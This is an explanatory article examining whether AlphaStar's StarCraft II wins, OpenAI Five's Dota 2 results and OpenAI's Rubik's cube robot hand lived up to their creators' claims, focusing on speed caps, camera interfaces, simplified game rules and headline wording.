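# Were the AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Rubik's cube results what they were said to be?

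## What did the three systems do, and what was claimed for them?

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Dactyl are machine-learning systems, which are programs that improve through practice or data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2 and Dactyl to control a five-fingered robot hand. By October 2019, Dactyl could sometimes return a scrambled Rubik's cube to its solved state. Both game programs beat professional players, and the laboratories took the three results as evidence that one family of methods could work on problems much messier than chess or Go. Players, journalists and other researchers soon disputed parts of that account.

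### How the systems learned

All three systems relied on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, about 159 million in the final OpenAI Five. At each step the network receives a description of the situation and gives a probability for each available action. The program picks an action according to those probabilities, the game or simulation moves forward, and a formula the researchers wrote in advance assigns a reward or a penalty. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the rewards used for OpenAI Five: 5 points for a win, a few for destroying an enemy tower, a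 tiny amount for each unit of gold, and minus 1 when a character dies. The small rewards help because a game involves about 20,000 decisions, and the final result alone gives little indication of which ones were good.

The network learns to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. In its first announcement of OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. OpenAI Five made a decision roughly every 0.13 seconds, so a reward lost half its weight after 46 seconds at the lower value and after five minutes at the higher one. At the lower value, training would have given very little weight to plans whose rewards arrive several minutes later.

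Self-play means training an agent by having it play against current or past copies of itself. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, and nobody has to supply examples of good play. OpenAI Five started with random parameters, and its characters wandered aimlessly in the earliest games. After several days of training, they followed basic human strategies. It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. OpenAI (2019) reports that it had played about 45,000 years of Dota by April 2019. The older opponents are meant to prevent forgetting, a problem that DeepMind's 30 October post, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock is replaced by one that favours paper, then by one that favours scissors, and then the cycle repeats. DeepMind found that even practice against a mixture of all past strategies did not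 produce strong StarCraft agents, so it trained a league of many agents, some of which were there only to expose the flaws of the main ones.

Imitation learning trains an agent to predict what human players did in recorded games. AlphaStar started this way, from anonymised games that StarCraft's publisher had released, and by October 2019 the imitation stage alone gave an agent that played better than 84% of active players. DeepMind thought this stage close to indispensable: with so many possible actions, a league starting from nothing would have had almost no chance of finding good strategies. OpenAI Five did without it, and so did Dactyl. (There is one small exception. Berner and colleagues used statistics from human games to vary, during training, the items that the characters bought.)

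### The two games

StarCraft II, from Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time strategy game, so both sides act continuously instead of taking turns. In tournaments, two players usually meet over a series of games. Each chooses one of three "races", Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies, and most professionals specialise in one. A player starts with a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, research and an army, and uses the army to try to destroy the opponent's base. The map stays dark except near a player's own units and buildings, so players have to send units to find out what the opponent is doing. The screen also shows only part of the map at a time, and the player has to move a camera around it.

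Players divide the game's skills into macro, which means managing the economy, production and overall plan, and micro, which means controlling individual units in battle. A player with the smaller army can often win a fight through better micro, so speed is valuable. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM), and professionals average in the hundreds.

Dota 2, made by Valve, is played by two teams of five on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. A team wins by destroying the "ancient", a structure in the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, which has its own abilities, and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. Players have much less to control than in StarCraft but must coordinate much more. Before play begins, they choose their heroes from a pool that held 117 at the time of OpenAI's project. In professional matches,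 teams compete in this draft too, because how well a hero does depends on its teammates and opponents. As in StarCraft, each team can't see most of the map.

Both laboratories picked their game because it has features that chess and Go lack. DeepMind's announcement of 24 January, *AlphaStar* (2019), called StarCraft a "grand challenge" because no single strategy is best, important information is hidden, the benefit of an early decision may appear only much later, play never pauses, and an agent has on average about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step. OpenAI chose Dota 2 for nearly the same reasons. OpenAI Five makes 20,000 decisions in a game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, adds that StarCraft was also a practical choice, because a popular game that its makers have balanced for competition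 has very strong human players to test against and many people who can judge how hard the task is.

OpenAI also hoped that systems able to master such games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". It chose Dota expecting to need new kinds of algorithm, but reported in 2019 that an existing algorithm was enough when run at sufficient scale.

### The robot hand

Dactyl applied the same training method to a physical robot hand instead of a game. The hand, called the Shadow Dexterous Hand, has been sold since 2005 and has 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Few people had found a use for it because it is so hard to control. OpenAI began working towards a Rubik's cube in May 2017. According to Irpan (2019), it took two months to solve the cube with a simulated hand, another year to get a real hand to turn a solid block, and 14 more months to move from the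 block to the cube.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the block stage. The hand held a block on its palm and had to rotate it to a target orientation. Each time it succeeded, it received a new target, until it dropped the block. The reward at each step was the angle by which the block had come closer to the target, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for a drop. Learning by trial and error takes far more attempts than a physical hand can make, so all the training took place in a simulator. No simulator matches reality exactly, so the researchers used domain randomization. They varied the simulator's physics and appearance, because a network that can handle thousands of slightly different simulations is more likely to work on a real robot. The block's mass, for instance, ranged from half to one and a half times its normal value.

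The cube is harder because the fingers have to both hold it steady and turn its parts. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, reduced the job to two movements: a flip, which brings a new face to the top, and a quarter turn of the top face. They also automated the randomization, so that the simulated worlds grew more varied whenever the network did well enough on the current ones. An existing program, the Kociemba solver, chose the sequence of moves, and the network only had to carry it out.

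### Timeline

The Dota dates below follow Berner and colleagues' list of matches, and the dates of AlphaStar's private matches follow Korzekwa.

- **25 June 2018:** OpenAI announces OpenAI Five, which has begun to beat amateur teams.
- **30 July 2018:** OpenAI presents Dactyl turning a block.
- **5 August 2018:** OpenAI Five wins a best-of-three against commentators and former professionals.
- **22–23 August 2018:** OpenAI Five loses to two professional line-ups at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament.
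- **12 December 2018:** AlphaStar beats the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 in private.
- **19 December 2018:** AlphaStar beats a stronger professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 in private.
- **24 January 2019:** DeepMind reveals both results, and MaNa beats a newer version of AlphaStar live.
- **13 April 2019:** OpenAI Five beats OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0.
- **18–21 April 2019:** OpenAI lets the public play against OpenAI Five online.
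- **10 July 2019:** DeepMind and Blizzard announce that AlphaStar will play anonymously on the European ladder, the game's online ranking system.
- **15 October 2019:** OpenAI publishes the Rubik's cube result.
- **30 October 2019:** DeepMind announces the AlphaStar paper in *Nature*.

### What the laboratories claimed

OpenAI at first claimed only that its team "has started to defeat amateur human teams", and that it did so "with restrictions". After the match against OG, it made the much stronger claim that OpenAI Five was "the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game". Later that year, Berner and colleagues wrote of "superhuman performance on a difficult task".

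DeepMind's announcement of January 2019 presented AlphaStar as "the first Artificial Intelligence to defeat a top professional player", in matches played "without any game restrictions". The second phrase is reasonable as a description of the rules, since AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II. But the agents could play only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, and they received a list of every visible unit on the whole map without having to move a camera. DeepMind attributed the wins to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than to speed or the way the program saw the game, but a 10–0 score cannot establish why AlphaStar won.

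By October DeepMind was describing the January agent as a "preliminary version". The new one played all three races, saw the game through a camera and had stricter limits on its speed. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported that it had reached Grandmaster, the top league of the online ladder, with each race, and was "above 99.8% of officially ranked human players". DeepMind's post that day again used the words "without any game restrictions", this time for a much wider test. The paper's title does not claim that the agent was better than the best professionals, which is a different claim from being better than 99.8% of ranked players.

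OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) described its robot hand as handling objects with "unprecedented dexterity". MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate a cube* (2018) also described the dexterity as remarkable, though "nowhere near as agile" as a human hand. OpenAI later gave both a paper and a blog post the title *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019). The post's opening sentence credits the learned part of the system: "We've trained a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube".

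### Three kinds of complaint

The objection to AlphaStar's first matches was that the program had a physical advantage. Korzekwa reports that many observers attributed its victories to speed and accuracy beyond any human's, and that people he surveyed also gave weight to its view of the whole map. If they were right, AlphaStar might have won with ordinary strategy and superhuman speed and accuracy. DeepMind itself, in its January announcement, had faulted earlier StarCraft programs for, among other things, relying on "superhuman capabilities". One can investigate why AlphaStar won by measuring what it did in the recorded games and by seeing how it performs under tighter limits.

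The trouble with OpenAI Five was that it played a simplified game. The program supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and its early matches changed other rules too. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) acknowledged that many observers had found the previous match, with its extra item-carrying couriers, unlike "Real Dota". The rules also kept changing, so Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) suggested that it might be unfair to compare two matches from the same month. A simplified game can be fair to both sides, because the humans play under the same rules, but how much a win shows about the full game depends on how much of the difficulty lay in the parts left out.

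The Rubik's cube result drew a complaint that its headline seemed to credit learning with work done by other software. Most people think of the cube as a puzzle, so a reader told that neural networks "solve" it will naturally suppose that they worked out the moves. Some coverage encouraged this. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI uses new simulation technique to teach a robot how to solve a Rubik's Cube* (2019) said that the hand had figured out how to unscramble the cube "without instructions from a human". MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, by contrast, described the achievement as dexterity rather than puzzle-solving. Liang and Kurenkov's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* is subtitled "separating progress from PR".

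OpenAI disclosed the division of labour. The blog post names Kociemba's algorithm, and Akkaya and colleagues state that their key problem was sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence". The dispute is therefore over wording, and it would remain even if the hand had never dropped a cube. In fact, the hand usually failed on the hardest scrambles. The same complaint applies in a milder form to OpenAI Five, since its item purchases and courier were controlled by hand-written rules.

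## Did AlphaStar win its first matches by acting faster than people can?

AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 were against TLO and MaNa, two professionals from Team Liquid. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race the agents could play. MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. The agents he faced had trained for a further week. Each game was against a different agent, and the agents tended to build different units, so neither player could face an agent again after learning how it played.

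### The published averages

In DeepMind's announcement, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on an observation. Its lower APM seemed to support DeepMind's view that better decisions had won the games.

TLO's figure is nearly useless for this comparison. On 29 January 2019, five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a note to its chart explaining that TLO used rapid-fire hotkeys and a keyboard setup that generated many extra commands when he assigned units to groups. With rapid-fire, a player who holds down a key repeats an order far faster than anyone could by tapping the key. Korzekwa notes that a suitably adjusted computer will register more than 100 repeats a second, or more than 6,000 APM. DeepMind also conceded that AlphaStar's "effective APM bursts are sometimes higher than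 both players". This matters more than the correction about TLO, because the critics were complaining about bursts.

Effective APM, or EPM, leaves out repeated and pointless commands, so it can be much lower than APM. Korzekwa, who describes himself as a weak player, played two games against StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent and deliberately added useless clicks in one of them. His average rose from 50 APM to 130, but he did about as well in both games. EPM corrects for this, but somebody has to decide which commands were useless. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, discussing a tool for the original StarCraft, calls this a strong assumption. For instance, online players sometimes repeat an order on purpose in case the first is lost to connection lag.

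Even a perfect count of useful actions would be misleading as an average, because a few seconds of fighting can decide a StarCraft game. At AlphaStar's average of 277 APM, a ten-minute game has 2,770 actions. If the game included six five-second bursts at 600 APM, the bursts would use 300 actions. The other 2,470 actions, over nine and a half minutes, would average 260 APM. So an agent could more than double its speed in every important fight and raise its average for the whole game only from 260 to 277 APM.

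The delay of 350 milliseconds is also an average. David Silver of DeepMind explained it in a question session the team held on Reddit after the broadcast. Each time AlphaStar's network chose an action, it also chose how long to wait before its next observation. The wait averaged about 250 milliseconds, and computing an action and communicating with the game added about 100. When the network chose a short wait, or when something happened just before an observation was due, AlphaStar could respond much faster than average.

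### What the speed limits allowed

DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act in short bursts as well as on average. Irpan lists most of the limits, which the team gave in the Reddit session. The limits applied over four lengths of time at once, and DeepMind's software discarded any action that exceeded them.

| Length of window | Cap in APM | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
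| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The shortest window gives the agent the most freedom. A cap of 600 APM over five seconds allows 600 × 5/60 = 50 actions, and nothing in the rule spreads them evenly. The agent may take all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, if it then does nothing for four seconds. Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes the technology site Ars Technica making this point, along with the less extreme case of 15 actions a second for three seconds. (DeepMind later allowed the version that played online only 22 actions in five seconds.)

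AlphaStar probably never came close to 50 actions in a second. According to Silver, the network needed about 50 milliseconds to compute an action. If it computed its actions one after another, it could take about 20 a second, and would have needed two and a half seconds to use up its allowance. But it could have kept up 15 a second for three seconds, and no person can give 15 separate, accurately aimed orders in even one second.

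Irpan reports that viewers saw even higher numbers, with AlphaStar's APM reaching 900 and sometimes 1,500. These readings don't prove that AlphaStar exceeded DeepMind's caps, because the game's counter and the caps used different units. Blizzard's counter records an order with a target, such as an attack on a particular unit, as two actions, while DeepMind counted it as one. An agent that stayed within 600 by DeepMind's count could therefore show up to 1,200 on the screen, and a reading of 1,500 would be consistent with a burst shorter than five seconds. A user of the gaming forum Hive Workshop claimed that AlphaStar peaked at over 1,000 *effective* actions per minute in its fourth game against MaNa. If that number came from the game's display, it can't be compared directly with DeepMind's caps either.

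DeepMind said it had based the caps on human statistics and had consulted TLO and Blizzard. Whether the caps made AlphaStar play at human speed depends on what human players are doing when they reach 600 APM.

### Speed in battle

Korzekwa investigated this in September 2019 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the progress of AI. He used replay files, which record every command in a game, and counted both sides' actions with the same program.

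Korzekwa's comparison of MaNa and AlphaStar in their second game shows why the totals had misled people. MaNa averaged 270 APM to AlphaStar's 180, and his best five seconds reached 615 to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa hit his peak early, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and the building that produces them, and he gave almost no new orders. Korzekwa guesses that he may have been warming up his fingers.

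AlphaStar acted fastest near the end, in the fight that probably decided the game, and nearly every action in those seconds needed precise timing. It moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them bunched together, concentrated fire on his most vulnerable units, and lifted others off the ground with a special ability so that they could not fight. Once most of MaNa's army was dead, it attacked his workers.

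Even the best human players reach their highest speeds on easier tasks. Korzekwa examined ten seconds in which Serral, one of the top players at the time, kept up 600 actions per minute. Serral had just finished directing two battles and was mostly looking after his base. About a third of his 100 actions came from holding down a key to turn a row of larvae into new units.

To find out how fast people act during combat, Korzekwa then collected 15 replays of professional tournament games. He had asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name the fastest professionals and looked for games with at least one of them. He recorded about ten peaks in the rate of actions, measured over five seconds, from each of these games and each of AlphaStar's five games against MaNa. Roughly half were the highest peaks in the whole game, and the rest came from combat.

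Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, most of their peaks fell between 200 and 350. Some were higher, but in each one he checked, the player seemed to be mixing combat orders with repeated clicks or orders to produce new units. Allowing for that, he could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450. One professional won a game with a highest recorded combat peak of only 215.

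In 14 five-second bursts of combat, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute, and in six of them it averaged more than 500. Even in the win over MaNa where it needed the least speed, its peak was just under 500. Korzekwa found no wasted clicks or idle switching between groups of units in these bursts.

These counts explain how DeepMind could take its caps from human play and still give AlphaStar an inhuman advantage. People can reach 600 APM when many of the actions are repeats or simple key presses, but not when they are carefully aimed orders in the middle of a battle. DeepMind allowed AlphaStar as many actions as people take, but the agent didn't have people's difficulty in using them, and it could save its quick actions for when they would do the most damage.

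Even at the same number of actions per minute, AlphaStar would have controlled its army better than a person because its actions were more accurate. It specified a unit and the coordinates for its order, so it never had to find one damaged unit in a crowd and click on it with a mouse. DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise" than a human's.

Korzekwa's study has weaknesses, most of which he lists himself. He judged by eye whether a player was fighting, and he is not an expert on the game. The program that counted the actions sometimes seemed to place events a few seconds from when they happened, a serious error when the window is only five seconds long. The length of the window was somewhat arbitrary. The program also left out some commands, including camera movements, and he did not check exactly which.

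His treatment of the highest peaks may be biased. He discounted the fastest human ones because they included production orders, but AlphaStar's peak in the second game included a few too. But he had deliberately looked for fast human players, which should have made the gap look smaller. He did not analyse the five games against TLO, so his measurements cannot explain those wins.

The errors would have to be large to remove the difference. A peak of 500 APM is about one and a half to two and a half times what the professionals usually reached in combat. The margin over the fastest human play is much less secure, since 500 is only 11 to 25% above Korzekwa's estimated human ceiling of 400 to 450. He was comfortable saying that AlphaStar's advantage was large enough to have "substantially influenced the match" against MaNa, and he thought that it had probably won through speed. But he thought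 this was harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics believed.

### The Stalker battle

Viewers saw the most striking example in the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar had built an army mostly of Stalkers, walking machines that shoot from a distance and are available early in the game. MaNa had Immortals, heavier units that players commonly use to beat Stalkers. Between two human players, the side with the Immortals would expect to win.

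Stalkers have an ability called Blink, which moves them a short distance in an instant. A player can use it to pull a damaged Stalker out of range just before it would die. The Stalker survives to shoot again, and the enemy has to find a new target. To do this well, a player has to notice which Stalker is in danger, select it from the crowd, choose a safe place for it and give the order in time, then do the same for the next one.

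AlphaStar attacked MaNa's army with three groups of Stalkers from different directions at the same time. They struck, withdrew and struck again. Irpan says they gradually wore down MaNa's Immortals until none were left, which ended the game. A human player would have had to jump between three parts of the map to direct such an attack, but AlphaStar could see all of them at once.

A match report on the StarCraft site TL.net, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), compared AlphaStar's Blink control and complicated flanking movements to those of bots with inhuman speed. In the discussion below the report, one player estimated that AlphaStar's control made its army as effective as one 10 to 20% larger. The estimate is only an impression, but an advantage that large would decide many evenly matched battles.

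MaNa came to a similar conclusion. In the Reddit session, somebody asked the two professionals whether AlphaStar had won through its decisions or its mechanics (how it executed its orders). MaNa replied that it had won whenever the two armies were about the same size, and that unit control was the best part of its play. He remembered few moments when a decision had been crucial, so he attributed its victory to mechanics. A beaten player has some motive to say this, but MaNa had also praised AlphaStar warmly in DeepMind's announcement, and he was well placed to judge because he had played against it.

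The battle also shows how hard it is to separate speed from strategy. Building so many Stalkers against Immortals would be a bad plan for a human player, but it was a good one for AlphaStar because it could control them so well. Irpan suspects that the strategy works only with superhuman micro. A commenter on Korzekwa's essay went further, arguing that StarCraft becomes a much simpler game for anyone with that ability because the opponent's countermeasures stop working. If so, AlphaStar may have had little reason to learn the parts of the game that human players find hardest to plan.

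### Did DeepMind have to set the limits high?

Within two weeks of the broadcast, Aleksi Pietikäinen published an explanation online of why the caps were so generous. It became the best-known criticism of the matches. According to Boing Boing's summary, he claimed that AlphaStar played with superhuman speed and precision, that DeepMind had claimed to prevent this but had failed and most likely knew it, and that the failure occurred because AlphaStar could not unlearn a bad habit it had picked up from people.

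The recorded human games that AlphaStar first imitated are full of "spam clicking", the rapid repetition of unnecessary commands. Pietikäinen reasoned that under a strict cap, an agent that spams would use up its allowance on useless clicks and have too few actions left to play well, so DeepMind would have had to raise the cap. The agent would then have learned that it could also use the higher allowance for very fast, useful actions in battle, and it would have built its strategies around them.

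There is good evidence that AlphaStar was too fast. DeepMind admitted in a clarification that its bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded those of both players, and Korzekwa's later measurements support this. The size of the advantage is less certain. In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young (2019) recommends Pietikäinen's analysis, and in a comment below the post he says it found that AlphaStar could take two or three times as many actions in a fight as Serral, the fastest player in the world. Korzekwa's counts suggest a smaller gap between AlphaStar and the fastest humans.

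There is also good evidence that AlphaStar had learned to spam. In the Reddit session, Vinyals mentioned agents that repeated move orders and kept fiddling with their workers for no purpose, and he thought imitation might be the cause. So AlphaStar's raw APM, like a human player's, includes some wasted actions. But Korzekwa found none in the bursts during battle, so spam doesn't explain those.

Pietikäinen's link between spam clicking and the high caps is conjecture. It requires DeepMind to have tried lower caps and found that the agents played badly, but DeepMind had published no such experiment. DeepMind's own explanation, that it copied the caps from human statistics, accounts for the same numbers. If spam clicking had been the obstacle, DeepMind could also have tried filtering the useless clicks out of the recorded games or subtracting a tiny amount of reward for every click. The version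 of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster later in 2019 also started with imitation but played under much stricter limits. So imitation did not make a high cap necessary, although it may still have caused trouble in the earlier version.

The accusation that DeepMind knew it had failed has the least support. DeepMind had the data, since it published the chart that showed AlphaStar's longer bursts. But Boing Boing, which was otherwise sympathetic to Pietikäinen, said DeepMind might have been misled by AlphaStar's low average speed and not realised its claims were wrong.

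In the discussion of Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all*, a reader objected to Pietikäinen's argument that AlphaStar's agents could not have developed strategies that rely on a speed advantage, because they had practised only against equally fast agents. The agents never learned to exploit a slow opponent, but by playing one another they would still learn which units benefit most from fast control. If fast control makes Stalkers unusually good, the agents will build Stalkers, and that choice becomes even stronger against a slower human player.

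### Was it also good at strategy?

AlphaStar could not have beaten MaNa through speed alone. For years, programs had been able to play StarCraft at thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute, but none had come close to a professional's level. Some could control dozens of units separately in a battle, which no person can do, and still lost to skilled players. AlphaStar played far better than these programs while acting far more slowly, so it must have learned something they lacked.

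AlphaStar had also learned judgement in battle. Irpan, who defends AlphaStar on this point, observes that micro consists of many small decisions. A player has to use the position and make-up of both armies to decide whether to attack or retreat, and has to guess where the rest of the enemy's army is. He was impressed by how well AlphaStar chose when to do each. An agent that gave 500 orders a minute would still lose its army if it attacked at the wrong times.

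AlphaStar also managed its economy well, and in one respect its approach was original. Human players usually stop building workers at a base before it reaches its maximum income, because each additional worker brings in less. AlphaStar kept building them, which delayed its first expansion to a new base but left it with workers to spare when an enemy raid killed some. Irpan calls this a reasonable strategy. DeepMind reports that the agents adopted it during training, after giving up the risky early attacks they had favoured at first.

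Both professionals praised AlphaStar's planning in DeepMind's announcement. TLO said it had shown him strategies he had not thought of. MaNa was impressed by its advanced moves and by how much its strategies varied from game to game. DeepMind chose which remarks to publish, but they show that two experts saw more in AlphaStar's play than speed.

The agents' results against each other also support this. In DeepMind's training matches, the agents that beat MaNa won 94% of their games against the ones that had beaten TLO. DeepMind described only one set of speed limits, so the later agents' advantage apparently didn't come from a higher cap. They had learned to play better within the same limits, although some of the improvement may have been in micro.

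Some people doubted that AlphaStar's decisions were as good as a professional's. The report on TL.net listed several that experts would question. Besides building too many workers, AlphaStar attacked defenders on high ground, where they have an advantage. One agent built a great many Disruptors, units with an explosive attack, and damaged its own army with them. MaNa criticised AlphaStar for sticking with basic units when it could have developed better ones. Some of these choices may have been mistakes that AlphaStar survived because it fought so well, and others may have been correct for a player with its abilities.

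The defence shows that AlphaStar was a competent strategist, perhaps of professional standard in its economy and in much of its planning. DeepMind went further and claimed that AlphaStar's decisions were *superior*. The experiment it cited compared an agent that had to move a camera with one that saw the whole map, so it did not test the effect of click rate. To rule out speed as the cause, DeepMind would have needed to lower the caps and show that AlphaStar still won, and it reported no such test in January.

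For many players, the wording of DeepMind's claim was a large part of the problem. Irpan points out that everything DeepMind said about AlphaStar's APM was true, including that its average was lower than the professionals' and that experts had helped to choose the caps. But viewers naturally took this to mean that AlphaStar would do nothing a person couldn't do, and then they saw it control its Stalkers in ways no person could. He thinks nobody would have been upset if AlphaStar had used thousands of APM throughout and DeepMind had said so. Young felt much the same. He admired the system and did not mind that the conditions favoured it, but he objected to DeepMind's suggestion that it had played under human restrictions.

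Irpan also proposed settling the matter by tightening the caps, perhaps with a limit for each second, and seeing what AlphaStar did. If it had been relying too heavily on its Stalkers, it would have to learn a different strategy or start losing. DeepMind did tighten the caps for the version that later played online. According to Scientific American, the purpose was to make sure AlphaStar was winning through better strategy and not just faster clicking.

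## How did AlphaStar fare with a camera and tighter speed limits?

Tighter speed limits could address only part of the complaint about the December matches, because AlphaStar could also see the game without moving a camera, which no person can do. In January 2019 DeepMind showed an agent that had to move a camera. By October it had combined a camera with much tighter speed limits and tested that version on the public ladder.

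### What the raw interface gave the first agents

The agents that won in December used the game's raw interface, a data feed listing the position, health and other properties of every visible unit on the whole map. The feed left out anything the agent's own units could not see, so the agents still had to scout. According to GamesBeat, DeepMind explained that AlphaStar looked at the map zoomed all the way out. Human players see only one screen in detail, plus a small overview map, so they can't watch their army while they look at their base.

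Korzekwa thought the advantage was probably significant, though it was unclear how large. AlphaStar used none of its limited actions to look around. It could also more easily direct units in several places at once, as it did with its three groups of Stalkers against MaNa.

The interface also let AlphaStar give orders without clicking on units. In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021), who had built a small-scale copy of the system, compared this raw interface with human-style control on a toy problem, starting a Protoss economy. To build something through the screen, an agent has to correctly move the camera, select a worker and place the building, in that order. The raw interface combines these steps into one action. By Liu's count, the agent faces about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ possibilities with human-style actions and about 17 million with raw ones. Liu's agent learned quickly with raw actions and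 made almost no progress with human-style ones.

DeepMind responded to the complaint about the view by saying that AlphaStar concentrated on one thing at a time anyway. Its January announcement reported that the agents "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO, and took this as a sign of an "implicit focus of attention". The announcement did not define a switch of context. If it meant that the agents moved from giving orders in one place to giving them in another, the figure doesn't measure how much they knew about the places they had left. A person who looks away from a battle has to remember how it stood and guess how it is going. AlphaStar still received every detail of the battle, so it could switch as often as a person and know exactly when to return.

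### The game that MaNa won

After the December matches, DeepMind trained two new agents against its existing league. One used the raw interface, and the other used a camera interface, which gave full detail only for the part of the map the agent chose to view. The camera agent could direct its actions only at places within that view.

During the broadcast of 24 January, MaNa won a live game against a prototype that used a camera and had trained for seven days. He won by harassment, raiding his opponent to do damage and cause distraction, and the agent failed to manage its units sensibly in response. This was AlphaStar's only loss in its eleven published games against the two professionals, and the only one of those games it played with a camera, so many viewers concluded that the camera had made the difference.

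Korzekwa considers three possible causes. The agent may have been unable to cope with the camera, it may not have trained for long enough, or AlphaStar may have had easily exploitable flaws all along, one of which MaNa had now found.

He favours the first two. This agent seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, as you would expect from a player who has to remember what is happening elsewhere. It had also trained for only about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, and no longer than the much weaker agents that beat TLO.

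But Korzekwa found it hard to dismiss the possibility that the December agents had the same flaw. An agent learns to defend against a tactic by facing it in training, and the league's agents faced only tactics that other agents used. If none of them harassed an opponent as MaNa did, the December agents might have been just as helpless against it. MaNa had also had five weeks to think about his defeats.

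DeepMind could have distinguished between these explanations by having MaNa play the new raw-interface agent, but it reported no such game. That agent had already been trained by the same procedure as the camera agent, so if MaNa had beaten it in the same way, the camera could not have been the main problem.

### Did the camera experiment support DeepMind's conclusion?

In the same announcement, DeepMind used the two new agents to argue that the interface had hardly mattered. It compared them by match-making rating (MMR), Blizzard's measure of a player's strength. MMR works much like the Elo ratings in chess, in that the difference between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. The camera agent exceeded 7,000 MMR and came close to the raw-interface agent. DeepMind's chart put both well above MaNa.

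These ratings came from an "internal leaderboard", on which agents played other agents. They are decent evidence that having to move a camera weakened an agent only slightly against other agents, but much weaker evidence about games against people. All the agents had learned from the same collection of human games and then from one another, so a weakness they shared would not have lowered any agent's rating. MaNa beat a camera agent at the first attempt, though it should have been a strong favourite if the leaderboard was a good guide. One loss doesn't refute a rating, since strong favourites sometimes lose, but the camera version had faced no other test against a human.

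DeepMind nevertheless concluded that AlphaStar had won the December matches by making better decisions. Its experiment did not test speed or reaction time, so at best it ruled out the interface as the cause of the wins.

### The rules of October 2019

DeepMind worked out new conditions with Blizzard and professional players, including TLO, for the version of AlphaStar in the *Nature* paper. The table compares these conditions with those of the December matches.

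| | December 2018 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View of the map | Everything visible, all the time | Camera |
| Most actions in five seconds | 50 | 22, not counting duplicates |
| Average wait between observations | About 250 ms | About 370 ms |
| Computing and connection delay | About 100 ms | About 110 ms |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | 1 | 4 |
| Length of league training | 14 days | 44 days |

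According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar receives an overview of the map and a list of units at each step, with some details of enemy units missing if they are outside the camera's view. It then chooses what to do, which of its units should do it, where, and how long to wait before its next observation. As in December, it can't respond to anything new until that observation, which sometimes comes several seconds later.

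The average wait and the delay add up to 480 milliseconds, compared with 350 under the old rules. With that average wait, AlphaStar usually took no more than 13 or 14 actions in five seconds, so the cap of 22 mattered mainly in bursts, which were what people had complained about.

Moving the camera now counted as one of the 22 actions, so looking around left fewer for everything else. DeepMind said in a footnote to its October post that a single action by the agent could include a selection, a command and a target, and that the game's own counter might record this as three actions. Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute, but by the game's count it could be as high as 792. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* also reports Vinyals saying that further limits applied over longer periods, to keep the average reasonable.

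This version played on four maps (Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy), although the article described it as able to play on any map. Blizzard had changed the official set of seven maps a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind used the four that remained from the old set instead of retraining. This was a small concession, since human players may also restrict themselves to four maps.

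### What stayed unlike a human player

AlphaStar still received numbers that a person has to estimate from the screen, rather than a picture of the game. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that if 32 units faced 31 similar ones, for example, AlphaStar might be able to tell that it had the advantage. He called such cases marginal and said people are good at judging these things by intuition.

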